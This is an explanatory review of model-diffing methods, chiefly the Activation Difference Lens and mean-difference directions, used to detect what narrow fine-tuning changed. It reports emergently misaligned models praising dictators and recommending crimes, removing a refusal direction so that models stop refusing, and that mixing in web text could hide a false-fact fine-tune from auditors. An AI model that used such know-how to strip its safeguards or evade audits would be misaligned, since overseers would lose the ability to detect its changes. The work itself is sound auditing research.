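# Dictionary-free model diffing: reading fine-tuning from activation differences and weight deltas

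## What is compared, and what a feature dictionary adds

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two models, usually a language model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised body of text. The name comes from software, where programmers review a new version by reading the "diff", a list of the changed lines, instead of the whole program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. The hope was to make safety audits easier by reviewing only how a model differs from one already in use. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) adds the practical reason that fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so its effects should be limited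 in scope and easier to understand than a whole model. Unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy also often enters during fine-tuning.

The base model is the model before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model is the same model afterwards. Some comparisons use a different model in place of the base, so the general term for the model being compared against is the reference model. Many methods begin by learning a dictionary of features common to both models, and *SharedSAE* (2026) still describes one such dictionary, the crosscoder, as the field's standard tool. Other methods skip the dictionary and directly analyze the activations and weights that fine-tuning changes.

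### Activations and weights

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. At each token position, the model keeps a running total that starts as the token's vector, and each layer in turn adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and uses another to produce the output it adds. The stream at each position is a vector with hundreds of dimensions in small models, and it can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns this vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

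Write h(x, ℓ, j) for the residual-stream vector on text x, after layer ℓ, at token position j. The activation difference is

δ(x, ℓ, j) = h_ft(x, ℓ, j) − h_base(x, ℓ, j),

with both models running on the same text. The subtraction makes sense only if the two models use the same coordinates, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis: one could rotate every vector in it, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Two models trained from separate random starts therefore have no reason to agree on what any coordinate means. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and usually stays close to them, so the coordinates mostly carry over.

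The other basic object is the weight delta. For any weight matrix W in the network,

ΔW = W_ft − W_base.

Full fine-tuning can change every entry of every matrix. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer parameters. It freezes the base matrix, of size d × k, and trains only two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), with r much smaller than d or k. The weight delta is BA times a constant α/r, so its outputs lie in a subspace of at most r dimensions. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. Applying the method with r = 4 to two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 cut the size of a saved fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, developers can add the delta to the base weights and run the model at its usual speed.

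LoRA produces a weight delta of known, small rank. After full fine-tuning, the delta may have full rank, and the analyst has to look for structure in it, for instance with singular value decomposition, which sorts a matrix's directions by strength. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that ordinary fine-tuning also makes changes of low "intrinsic rank". Their main evidence is that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288. This shows that a low-rank change can be sufficient, but it doesn't show that unrestricted training makes one.

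A line of algebra connects the two objects. If a matrix receives input z_base in the base model and z_ft in the fine-tuned one, its outputs differ by

W_ft z_ft − W_base z_base = ΔW z_ft + W_base (z_ft − z_base).

The term with ΔW is this matrix's own contribution, and the rest is a difference that arose earlier in the network and passed through the old weights. An activation difference in the middle of the network therefore mixes the effects of many weight changes, and it depends on the text the analyst picks. The weight delta can be computed without any text, so it doesn't indicate which inputs the model will receive in use.

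### Model organisms

To test a diffing method, researchers need a fine-tuned model whose change they already know. They make one, called a model organism, by training a model to have a certain behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which introduced the Activation Difference Lens for reading averaged activation differences, covers 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six were trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or money, which makes a model misbehave well outside those subjects (emergent misalignment). Another six play a guessing game in which they hide a secret word and give hints. The last developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning.

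The same paper warns against trusting these organisms too far. The training examples for one organism tend to share a subject, which may leave marks in the activations that broader training, such as turning a base model into a chat assistant, would not. A method can therefore do well on these organisms because they are easy tests.

### Dictionaries of features

Individual neurons are hard to read because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that the network fits in more of these directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly, which causes little interference as long as only a few are active at once. If both hold, recovering the directions is a known mathematical problem,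 sparse dictionary learning, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) observes.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that attempts this for one model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of non-negative numbers f_i, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions d_i:

ĥ = Σ_i f_i d_i + b.

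Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on how much of the dictionary is in use. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a dictionary on a one-layer transformer and reported more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same text, computes a single list f_i, and rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own directions, d_i^base and d_i^ft. The penalty becomes λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i^base‖ + ‖d_i^ft‖). Comparing the two lengths then sorts the features. If d_i^base has shrunk to nothing while d_i^ft has not, the feature looks new to the fine-tuned model; if the lengths are similar, it looks shared. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other gives, apart from a constant,

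δ ≈ Σ_i f_i (d_i^ft − d_i^base),

so a crosscoder is also a theory of the activation difference, one that splits it into named parts. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand features turned out to be specific to each model. They could not readily interpret most of these.

The analyst supplies much of this structure. Before training, the analyst chooses the number of features and the sparsity. The number of features was 1 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, 131,072 in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), and 17,000 to 20,000 in *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026). For sparsity, Minder and colleagues aimed for about 100 active features at a time, and Jiralerspong and Bricken aimed for 200. The dictionary also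 needs a training corpus, and it cannot learn a feature that never fires on that corpus. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chat logs.

### Why researchers look for alternatives

One reason to avoid feature dictionaries is the training they require. Every new pair of models needs its own crosscoder, and Kassem and colleagues trained each one on about 200 million tokens, including answers that the models first had to write to 200,000 prompts. Averaging activation differences requires no training, only running both models over some text. Kassem and colleagues argue that this saves less work than it seems to, because the Activation Difference Lens relies on a further AI agent that questions the models over many rounds, while a finished dictionary can be read directly.

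The text used to train a crosscoder also affects how many features appear exclusive to one model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues removed chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data, and the number of exclusive features fell by about 20 per cent, although neither model had changed.

Weak sensitivity to small changes has done more to prompt new methods than either of the other two weaknesses. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once per model, but also reduces the reconstruction error twice. If a feature lowers the total loss at all, sharing it therefore doubles the reduction. When places in the dictionary are scarce, shared features take them, and a feature exclusive to one model survives only by firing often, on unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In artificial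 data, the effect appeared with 700 true features and 1,024 places, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 places. They argue that places are also scarce for real models, since even the largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite error of treating an old concept as new. Minder and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty can shrink a concept's direction to zero in the base model even though the concept is present there, or can make the crosscoder represent one concept with different combinations of features in the two models. They found that many of the apparently new features in a chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B were such artefacts. Replacing the penalty with a fixed quota of active features, called BatchTopK, largely fixed the problem.

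BatchTopK crosscoders still often miss narrow changes. In tests by Kassem and colleagues, they found a feature shown to drive the trained behaviour in only four or five of ten model organisms (the paper gives both figures for one version), and a variant with designated shared features found one in six. The same paper's Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. It reserves 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that are not shared and adds a term to the training loss for errors in predicting the activation difference δ. It produced no exclusive features when run on two identical copies of a model. The insensitivity to narrow changes therefore comes from the usual training objective and not from dictionaries as such, though Delta-Crosscoder fixes it by training the dictionary to capture the activation difference, which is where dictionary-free methods start. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing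 MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports a similar problem outside fine-tuning, where the standard objective overestimates shared structure when two models' activations are very different.

A dictionary may also lack an entry for a direction that matters. Jiralerspong and Bricken took three directions in Llama that researchers can find without a dictionary, for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, and compared them with all 131,072 features. The closest matches had cosine similarities of only 0.35, 0.38 and 0.26. But a weighted average of the nearest shared features was enough to transfer the sycophancy direction to another model, Qwen, where it had much the same effect. So the dictionary contained much of the relevant information, spread over several entries.

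### Reading and testing a single vector

Without a dictionary, an activation difference is a column of several thousand numbers. A lens turns it into words. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the best-known one, the logit lens, in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. It takes a vector from the middle of the network and treats it as if it had come from the end:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U,

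where W_U is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm is the rescaling step that normally comes before it. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading. This can work because each layer only adds to a common total, so vectors halfway through tend to lie in roughly the same coordinates as the final ones. In effect the lens sets the contributions of all later layers to zero.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens is unreliable. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a small trained correction, A_ℓ h + b_ℓ, at each layer before the unembedding. Corrections trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, which is some evidence that fine-tuning leaves the activation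 coordinates unchanged. LayerNorm complicates applying the logit lens to δ because it rescales its input. The reading therefore reflects the direction of the difference but hardly its size, and it is not the same as subtracting one model's reading from the other's.

Steering tests whether a vector has any effect on behaviour. To steer by addition, one replaces h with h + αv at the chosen layer while the model writes, where v is the vector under test and α sets the strength. To steer by projection, one removes whatever part of h lies along v:

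h − (h · v̂) v̂, with v̂ = v / ‖v‖.

Addition tests whether the direction can produce a behaviour, and projection tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The strength α needs tuning because too large a value yields gibberish. Even when addition produces the behaviour, the model may not use the direction without intervention. Kassem and colleagues steered a base model along a direction from their dictionary and got it to endorse a false baking fact that only the fine-tuned model had learned. This could mean that the base model already contained the relevant feature, or only that steering in that direction produces the endorsement.

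### Two views of features

The choice between those readings depends on what a feature is. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. They want interpretability to uncover the representations a network has learned, whether or not these match human concepts. This is a realist view, on which features exist in the network regardless of the method used to find them. Instrumentalists treat talk of features as a tool for prediction and control that need not describe anything in the network. If two dictionaries of different sizes, trained on the same pair of models, gave different lists of what changed, a realist would ask which list is closer to the truth, while an instrumentalist would ask which is more useful, and for what.

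Some researchers who build feature dictionaries stop short of claiming that the features show how the model actually works. Lindsey and colleagues say that going from neurons to crosscoder features moves away from the literal model towards a simplified equivalent, which may still be useful despite what is lost. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether their features correspond to real differences in mechanism or to more superficial differences in representation.

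Subtracting one average activation from another requires no feature list or sparsity penalty. But researchers then interpret the resulting vector as "baking" or "risky investment", and may add it to a model's activations as the direction for that behaviour. This raises the question of whether a method without a dictionary still presupposes features.

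## Mean activation differences on unrelated text

Julian Minder, who also worked on the BatchTopK crosscoder, led the work on *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (ICLR 2026). The paper's central claim is that narrow fine-tuning, meaning training on a single subject or task, leaves information about itself in the activations even when the model is processing unrelated text. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, averages the activation difference over web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. It then turns the average into lists of words and uses it to steer the model's answers.

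### From web text to five vectors

The researchers took 10,000 texts from a general web corpus and ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on each. They recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens and averaged the activation difference separately at each position:

δ̄_j = (1/10,000) Σ_x δ(x, ⌊L/2⌋, j), for j = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4,

where L is the number of layers. This gives five vectors for each pair of models. The calculation needs no access to the fine-tuning data.

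Each difference equals the mean for its position plus a remainder, δ(x, j) = δ̄_j + r(x, j), and the remainders at each position sum to zero over the corpus. The mean therefore captures a shift that fine-tuning adds to almost any text. A change that occurs on only one text in a thousand is divided by a thousand in the mean. If fine-tuning taught a model to misbehave after a rare phrase and altered nothing else, the five mean vectors would show almost no sign of it.

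The researchers chose the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest representations. When they later compared four depths in two small models, the word lists were more relevant at later layers, but steering worked best from the middle. They also tested positions up to 128 tokens into the text. The most informative position varied by model and organism. Later positions still held some information about the training, but generally less.

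### Patchscope

The researchers read each mean difference with both the logit lens and Patchscope. The logit lens treats a middle-layer direction as if it were already in the form the output layer uses. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) addresses this weakness with a variant called the Jacobian lens. Patchscope, which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024, runs the mean difference through the model's remaining layers. It gave more relevant words than the logit lens in these experiments.

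Patchscope starts from a prompt that repeats words in pairs, "man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The pattern leads the model to copy whatever comes next. At the middle layer, the researchers replace the vector at the question mark with λδ̄_j, where λ is a scaling factor. The later layers process the new vector as if it represented a word, and the researchers read the result from the model's next-token probabilities. If the vector resembles the model's internal representation of "cake", the model should produce "cake" or something close to it. Words from the prompt also tend to appear in the output, so the researchers used three prompts with different words and kept only tokens that ranked in the top 16,384 for all three.

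The scale needs tuning, as it does in steering. The researchers first rescaled each difference to the typical length of the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer, so that small and large differences enter the prompt at the same length. They excluded the first three tokens when calculating the typical length, because activations there are often abnormally large. They then tried 30 multipliers between 0.5 and 200. The language model GPT-5 mini compared the resulting word lists ten at a time and picked the one with the largest set of words related in meaning. It then compared the winners from each batch with one another. The researchers gave it no information about the subject of the fine-tuning.

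This selection could create a theme where there is none, because a grader looking for related words in 30 lists may find some by chance. The grader's instructions also include a worked example in which the right answer is a list about baking, the subject of one group of organisms. When the researchers repeated the selection with two other graders, the three agreed only moderately on the best multiplier, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The main safeguard is a comparison with the average activations of the base and fine-tuned models, each read separately. The researchers found far fewer relevant words in these than in the difference.

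### The cake and cat organisms

One organism, built on the chat model Gemma 3 1B, learned false baking advice from 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. The advice includes baking at 450°F, using butter straight from the freezer and adding a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. When Patchscope decoded a mean difference for this model, the most probable tokens were "Culinary" (52 per cent) and the Korean word for "you" (40 per cent). "Masterful", "culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" followed with small probabilities.

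The list mixes a subject with a tone and a way of addressing the reader, and averaging does not separate them. The mean difference is the sum of everything that shifted on average, so even a very readable vector may not correspond to a single feature.

To steer the fine-tuned model, the researchers added αδ̄_j at every token position while it answered 20 ordinary requests. They used binary search to find the largest α at which a grader still judged at least eight out of ten answers coherent, then repeated the search on two further prompts and averaged the results. One of the requests was for a clean two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The steered cake model responded with a heading, "Science in a Glass", and what looks like the start of a cake recipe. The published extract reproduces the subject and format of the training documents but none of the false advice.

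To measure this effect over many answers, the researchers converted texts into embeddings, vectors that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. Steered answers were much closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered answers were.

The organism with a preference for cats is more surprising, because it was trained only on number sequences and the reading therefore cannot come from words in its training data. For this model, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the top Patchscope token was an arrow with a probability of 95 per cent, which just continues the pattern of the prompt. But "cat" came fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth. The steered model produced "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for the same joke. The evidence is thin, however, because this was the only openly available model that reliably showed such a preference.

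Across all the organisms, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the best of the five positions were relevant to the fine-tuning. GPT-5 mini judged relevance from a description of the training and a list of the most frequent words in the data, and a token counted only if it was judged relevant in three separate runs. Other graders were stricter, especially Claude Haiku 4.5, but each still found many more relevant tokens for the activation difference than for the unsubtracted averages.

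A list of relevant tokens can be misleading if the base model already yields similar ones. Some organisms learned a false fact about comments in computer code. On Gemma 3 1B, Patchscope produced many programming words at the first position even from the base model's activations. The researchers excluded this organism from their summary of relevant tokens.

### Testing whether an auditor can use the readings

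Scoring relevance requires knowing what a model has learned, which an auditor would not know. The researchers therefore gave the readings to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of the 33 organisms had learned. The agent received the top 20 tokens from both lenses at all five positions, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. It could also send prompts to the base and fine-tuned models, and each prompt counted as one interaction. A black-box agent received only the unsteered answers but could have up to 50 interactions. Neither agent had any hint about the subject of the training.

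A grader with access to the true objective marked each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right subject, though for the misaligned organisms, noticing that the advice was odd was also enough. Grades of 4 and 5 required details. The researchers ran each GPT-5 agent five times per organism and averaged the grades. They also did one run with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that does not reason at length before answering.

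| Agent | Readings provided | Interactions | Grade 2 or above | Grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | No | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Yes | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Yes | 0 | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat | No | 50 | 12% | 6% |

With the readings and five interactions, GPT-5 found the broad objective of all but three organisms. It did nearly as well without asking either model anything, so the tokens and steered answers already contained most of the information about the subject. A statistical analysis, which added a third agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two more graders, found that access to the readings had the largest positive effect on grades. More interactions also helped, but the choice between GPT-5 and Gemini made no clear difference.

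The result for specific details is weaker than it looks. The abstract's claim that the agent is over 30 times better at these comes from comparing 30 per cent with 1 per cent. A single organism is 3 per cent of the sample, so 1 per cent is less than one organism, and a ratio with such a small denominator is unstable. With GPT-5 Chat, the ratio is 10. A grade of 4 is also fairly easy to reach for the false-fact organisms. It requires about a quarter of the key facts in general terms or a tenth of them exactly, so one exact fact is enough for the cake organism described above, which has seven key facts. The agent reported technical culinary instruction with an emphasis on scientific terms for that organism and earned a 3.

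Performance also varied by type of organism. The agent identified the preference for cats from the readings alone. In three of the six organisms trained on bad advice, it reliably detected the misaligned data or odd behaviour without interactions. The black-box agent did very well on the word-guessing models, which openly disclose the game when questioned, so the readings could add less there. The agent always received word lists and steered answers together, so the test does not show which helped more.

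### Does the fine-tuned model use the direction?

A direction can be readable without playing any part in what the model normally does. To test for this, the researchers ran both models in parallel on the same text. At the middle layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ̄ with the base model's:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖².

P projects any vector onto the line through δ̄, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Rearranging gives

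h̃ = h_ft − P(h_ft − h_base) = h_ft − Pδ.

The replacement therefore undoes the effect of fine-tuning along one direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Ordinary steering by projection would also remove the component the base model already had along that direction.

The researchers made this replacement at every token position and measured the change in cross-entropy loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token:

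Δ = (loss with the replacement) − (loss without it).

A positive Δ means the model predicts worse without the fine-tuned component. If the direction helps the model predict its training documents but worsens its predictions on other text, Δ should be positive on the fine-tuning data and negative on unrelated text.

The test covered three false-fact organisms on each of three models. On the fine-tuning data, Δ was clearly positive for all three models. On unrelated text, it was negative for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2, so these two models predicted that text better with the shift removed.

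Replacing part of an activation might do damage whatever the direction, so the researchers used 64 other vectors as a baseline. They made each one by running the base model on chat data, picking two token positions at random and subtracting one activation from the other. Both activations come from the model's own processing, so their difference probably lies in a part of the space that the model uses. Randomly drawn vectors would make a poor baseline because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they may fall mostly along directions that later layers don't use, and would then have almost no effect. The average effect of the 64 difference vectors was close to zero.

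Unlike in the other two models, Δ on unrelated text was slightly positive in Gemma 3 1B. It was about the same size as for the random differences, which also did more damage in Gemma than in the other models. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning moved Gemma's activations so far from the base model's that swapping in base activations along any direction disrupts it. If so, the test cannot show whether the shift harms Gemma on unrelated text. On the fine-tuning data, the effect was still much larger than the baseline.

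These results show that the direction affects how well the model predicts its training documents, but not that it carries the false beliefs. A model that assigned lower probability to culinary words would have a higher loss on baking documents even if it still recommended frozen butter, so the loss can't show whether the false belief is gone.

### Overfitting and data mixing

The researchers explain the shift as a form of overfitting. Every document in the cake organism's training set is about baking, so a constant shift towards baking improves predictions on all of them. The training set has no text on other subjects, where the shift would make predictions worse, so the model can lower its loss by applying the shift everywhere. The researchers connect this with catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before.

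Most of the organisms used LoRA, but low-rank training is not the cause of the traces, because they were slightly stronger when the researchers retrained three models with full fine-tuning. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, relevant words appeared in the average activations even without subtracting the base model's.

If the overfitting explanation is right, adding unrelated training text should weaken the shift, because a constant shift towards baking would then raise the loss on part of the data. The researchers kept the 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. One unrelated sample for every ten documents reduced the traces considerably. With one sample per document, no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting. With two per document, steered answers were almost no closer to the fine-tuning data than the baselines were, although some relevant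 words remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

Consistent with this, the causal test found that the replacement had about half as large an effect on the fine-tuning data in models trained on the mixture with twice as much web text. This was even though these models had also trained for three times as many steps, which should have moved them further from the base model and made the replacement more disruptive.

Mixing in web text also made the models learn the false facts less well. The score for this averages three tests, in which the model chooses between the true and the false version of a fact, answers open questions, and reads a description of each version and judges which is more likely. Llama 3.2 1B lost its traces at the smallest amount of web text, but its score fell too. The other two models' scores fell much less. Training on fewer documents weakened the traces and the false beliefs in a similar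 way. This complicates the overfitting account, since part of the reduction in traces may come from the model having learned less.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a more targeted remedy, did worse. It removes chosen directions from the activations throughout training so that the model cannot rely on them. Removing the space spanned by the five mean differences shrank the traces only modestly, perhaps because training produced the same effect through other directions.

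Mixing also worked less well on the emergently misaligned organisms, which the researchers retrained on ordinary chat data alongside the bad advice. The traces weakened but remained strong enough for the agent given readings to beat the black-box agent given 50 interactions. The models' misalignment fell slightly at most, and their answers were about as coherent as before.

The conference website lists the paper as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences*, and the abstract there says that mixing in unrelated data is enough to remove the bias. The full paper's abstract uses the more cautious "mostly remove". The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while the model still learns the intended behaviour, but later work conflicts on this point. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against arbitrarily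 adding chat data, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that interpretability results depend strongly on the training method.

### Broader fine-tuning

The researchers compared the pretrained and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models to see whether chat training leaves similar traces. They found no clear difference between the readings and the baselines. The one apparent exception, in Qwen3 1.7B, came from a single position with seven Chinese phrases such as "on the basis of" and "under the condition". It is hard to tell whether these phrases are related to chat training without the training data.

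This null result has a weakness. The developers' chat data was not available, so the researchers used a public dataset instead and gave the grader only a generic description of chat training. Helpfulness and a stable tone lack the obvious vocabulary of a false baking fact, so a word list may look irrelevant to the grader even if the mean difference reflects a real change. The steering results don't depend on word lists, but they compare the steered answers with the same public dataset.

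Between these extremes are three versions of a small Qwen vision-language model that other researchers had adapted to biomedical images, food or satellite pictures. Their training data was more varied than the organisms' data. Almost no relevant tokens appeared, and steering had only a small effect. Even so, the agent with readings and no interactions clearly outperformed the black-box agent with 50 interactions. With five interactions, it did worse, performing at about the level of the black-box agents. It often named the right subject after seeing the readings, then lost track of it while questioning the models. The agent also could not send images, which put it at a disadvantage with models trained to interpret them.

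### Is the trace an artefact?

The paper's warning that its organisms may be easy tests is also a serious objection to its method, because the Activation Difference Lens may be detecting a by-product of how researchers build model organisms. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), which compares the two models' output scores directly, adds that the lens depends on a very salient signal and gets worse as unrelated data dilutes that signal.

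The evidence rules out the version of this objection that attributes the traces to the measuring procedure. The same lenses reveal far less in the unsubtracted averages, and random activation differences have almost no causal effect on the loss. Fine-tuning changed the models in the way the readings indicate, but other kinds of fine-tuning might not change them in the same way.

People do fine-tune models on narrow data, and an auditor checking such a model can use the trace whether or not it counts as overfitting. The auditor may not even need the exact model the fine-tuning started from. For five false facts on two models, the researchers used the original pretrained model as the reference instead of the chat model, so the difference also included all the chat training. The trace became weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

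The researchers take this last result as a warning, since a signal that masks the effects of all of chat training is probably stronger than any that realistic fine-tuning would leave. Although the result makes the lens more useful for detecting narrow training, it makes the organisms less useful as tests of the lens. A developer could probably hide a false-fact fine-tune by mixing in enough web text, but this would not always work, because the misaligned organisms' traces partly survived the addition of chat data.

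Wang and colleagues use the artefact to test the model organisms themselves. They compute the mean activation difference on 10,000 web passages, read it with Patchscope and count how many of the resulting tokens a grader considers relevant to the training objective. They treat a higher count as a sign that the organism is less natural and less suitable for comparing interpretability methods. This test does not require such traces to be common in deployed models.

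## Difference-of-means directions for misalignment and character traits

The Activation Difference Lens subtracts one model's activations from another's on the same text. Other methods use a single model and subtract its average activation on one kind of text from its average on another. Researchers call both results mean differences and use both for steering, so they are easy to confuse, but they provide different information about fine-tuning.

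### Subtracting between models and within one

When a fine-tuned model and its reference model run on the same N texts, the average activation difference at a given layer is

δ̄ = (1/N) Σ_x [h_ft(x) − h_ref(x)].

For one model M and two sets of text, A and B, the within-model direction is

v_M = (1/|A|) Σ_{x∈A} h_M(x) − (1/|B|) Σ_{x∈B} h_M(x).

Set A might contain harmful answers and set B harmless ones. In an influential early example, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). Removing this direction from chat models largely stopped them from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

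The between-model difference comes from fine-tuning, because only the model varies. But it has no label, and it combines every average change, from subject to tone. The within-model direction has a label from the start, because the analyst chose A and B. It may still have nothing to do with fine-tuning, since the analyst can compute it even in a model that was never fine-tuned.

A little algebra shows what the within-model direction leaves out. If both models run on the same two sets of text, then

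v_ft − v_base = δ̄_A − δ̄_B,

where δ̄_A and δ̄_B are the average activation differences on each set. A shift that fine-tuning adds equally to all text appears in both terms and cancels. The within-model direction would therefore miss a constant shift towards baking, however large. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a similar case for character traits. Fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector b to the residual stream, and if b = αv for some trait direction v that the base model already has, fine-tuning amounts to steering. The trait direction would be the same before and after, and only the between-model difference would reveal the change.

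The two subtractions work well together. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) projects the between-model difference δ̄ onto a within-model direction v̂. The result, δ̄ · v̂, measures how far fine-tuning moved the model along that already-labeled direction.

Each subtraction can also pick up something irrelevant. A model trained on bad medical advice differs from its base model partly because it was trained on medical text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which does use a feature dictionary, uses as its reference model a harmless fine-tune from the same domain, so that changes due to the domain cancel. Within one model, misaligned and aligned answers may differ in content and style as well as in alignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) give this warning about their own direction in *Do Emergent Misalignment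 Models Share a Circuit?*. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoids most of this problem by running the model twice over the same answer, once with a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that describes the speaker as carefully cautious. The difference therefore cannot come from the words of the answer.

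### The emergent-misalignment direction

Fine-tuning a chat model on 6,000 examples of insecure code can lead it to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. To measure this, researchers ask the model open-ended questions and have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf notes that the original experiments found 20 per cent of answers misaligned on eight selected questions but 6 per cent on a wider set of 48.

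Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for a direction behind this behaviour in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Later papers give different accounts of the subtraction Soligo and colleagues used. Nadaf describes a contrast between a misaligned model and the model it came from, while Li, Dai and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), describe a difference of means over the misaligned model's own activations. Li and colleagues' account is more likely to be right because they extracted directions with the method themselves.

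Haseeb and Tahir calculated a within-model direction from 50 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. They averaged the fine-tuned model's residual stream over each answer's tokens. For each question, they then subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one, and they averaged these differences over the 50 questions. Averaging within each answer first gives long and short answers equal weight.

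By Nadaf's account, Soligo and colleagues took a direction from layer 24 and removed it by projection at every layer of a model that gave misaligned answers 17 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 0.25 per cent. When they removed it at layer 24 alone, the rate fell to 4 per cent. Other researchers have since run similar tests on models that were already misaligned:

| Experiment | What was removed during generation | Effect on misaligned answers |
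|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | One direction, at every layer | 17% to 0.25% |
| Soligo and colleagues | The same direction, at one layer | 17% to 4% |
| Li and colleagues | The model's own direction | 4.48% to 1.30% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | The model's own direction | 21% to 10% |
| Nadaf | A small subspace from the original model, at three layers | About 36% of them disappeared |

The rates come from different models, questions and graders, so only the before-and-after comparisons are very informative. Removing a direction helped every time, but by very different amounts. This may be partly because later layers can write a direction back after it is removed at an earlier layer, which would explain why removing it at every layer worked so much better in the same model.

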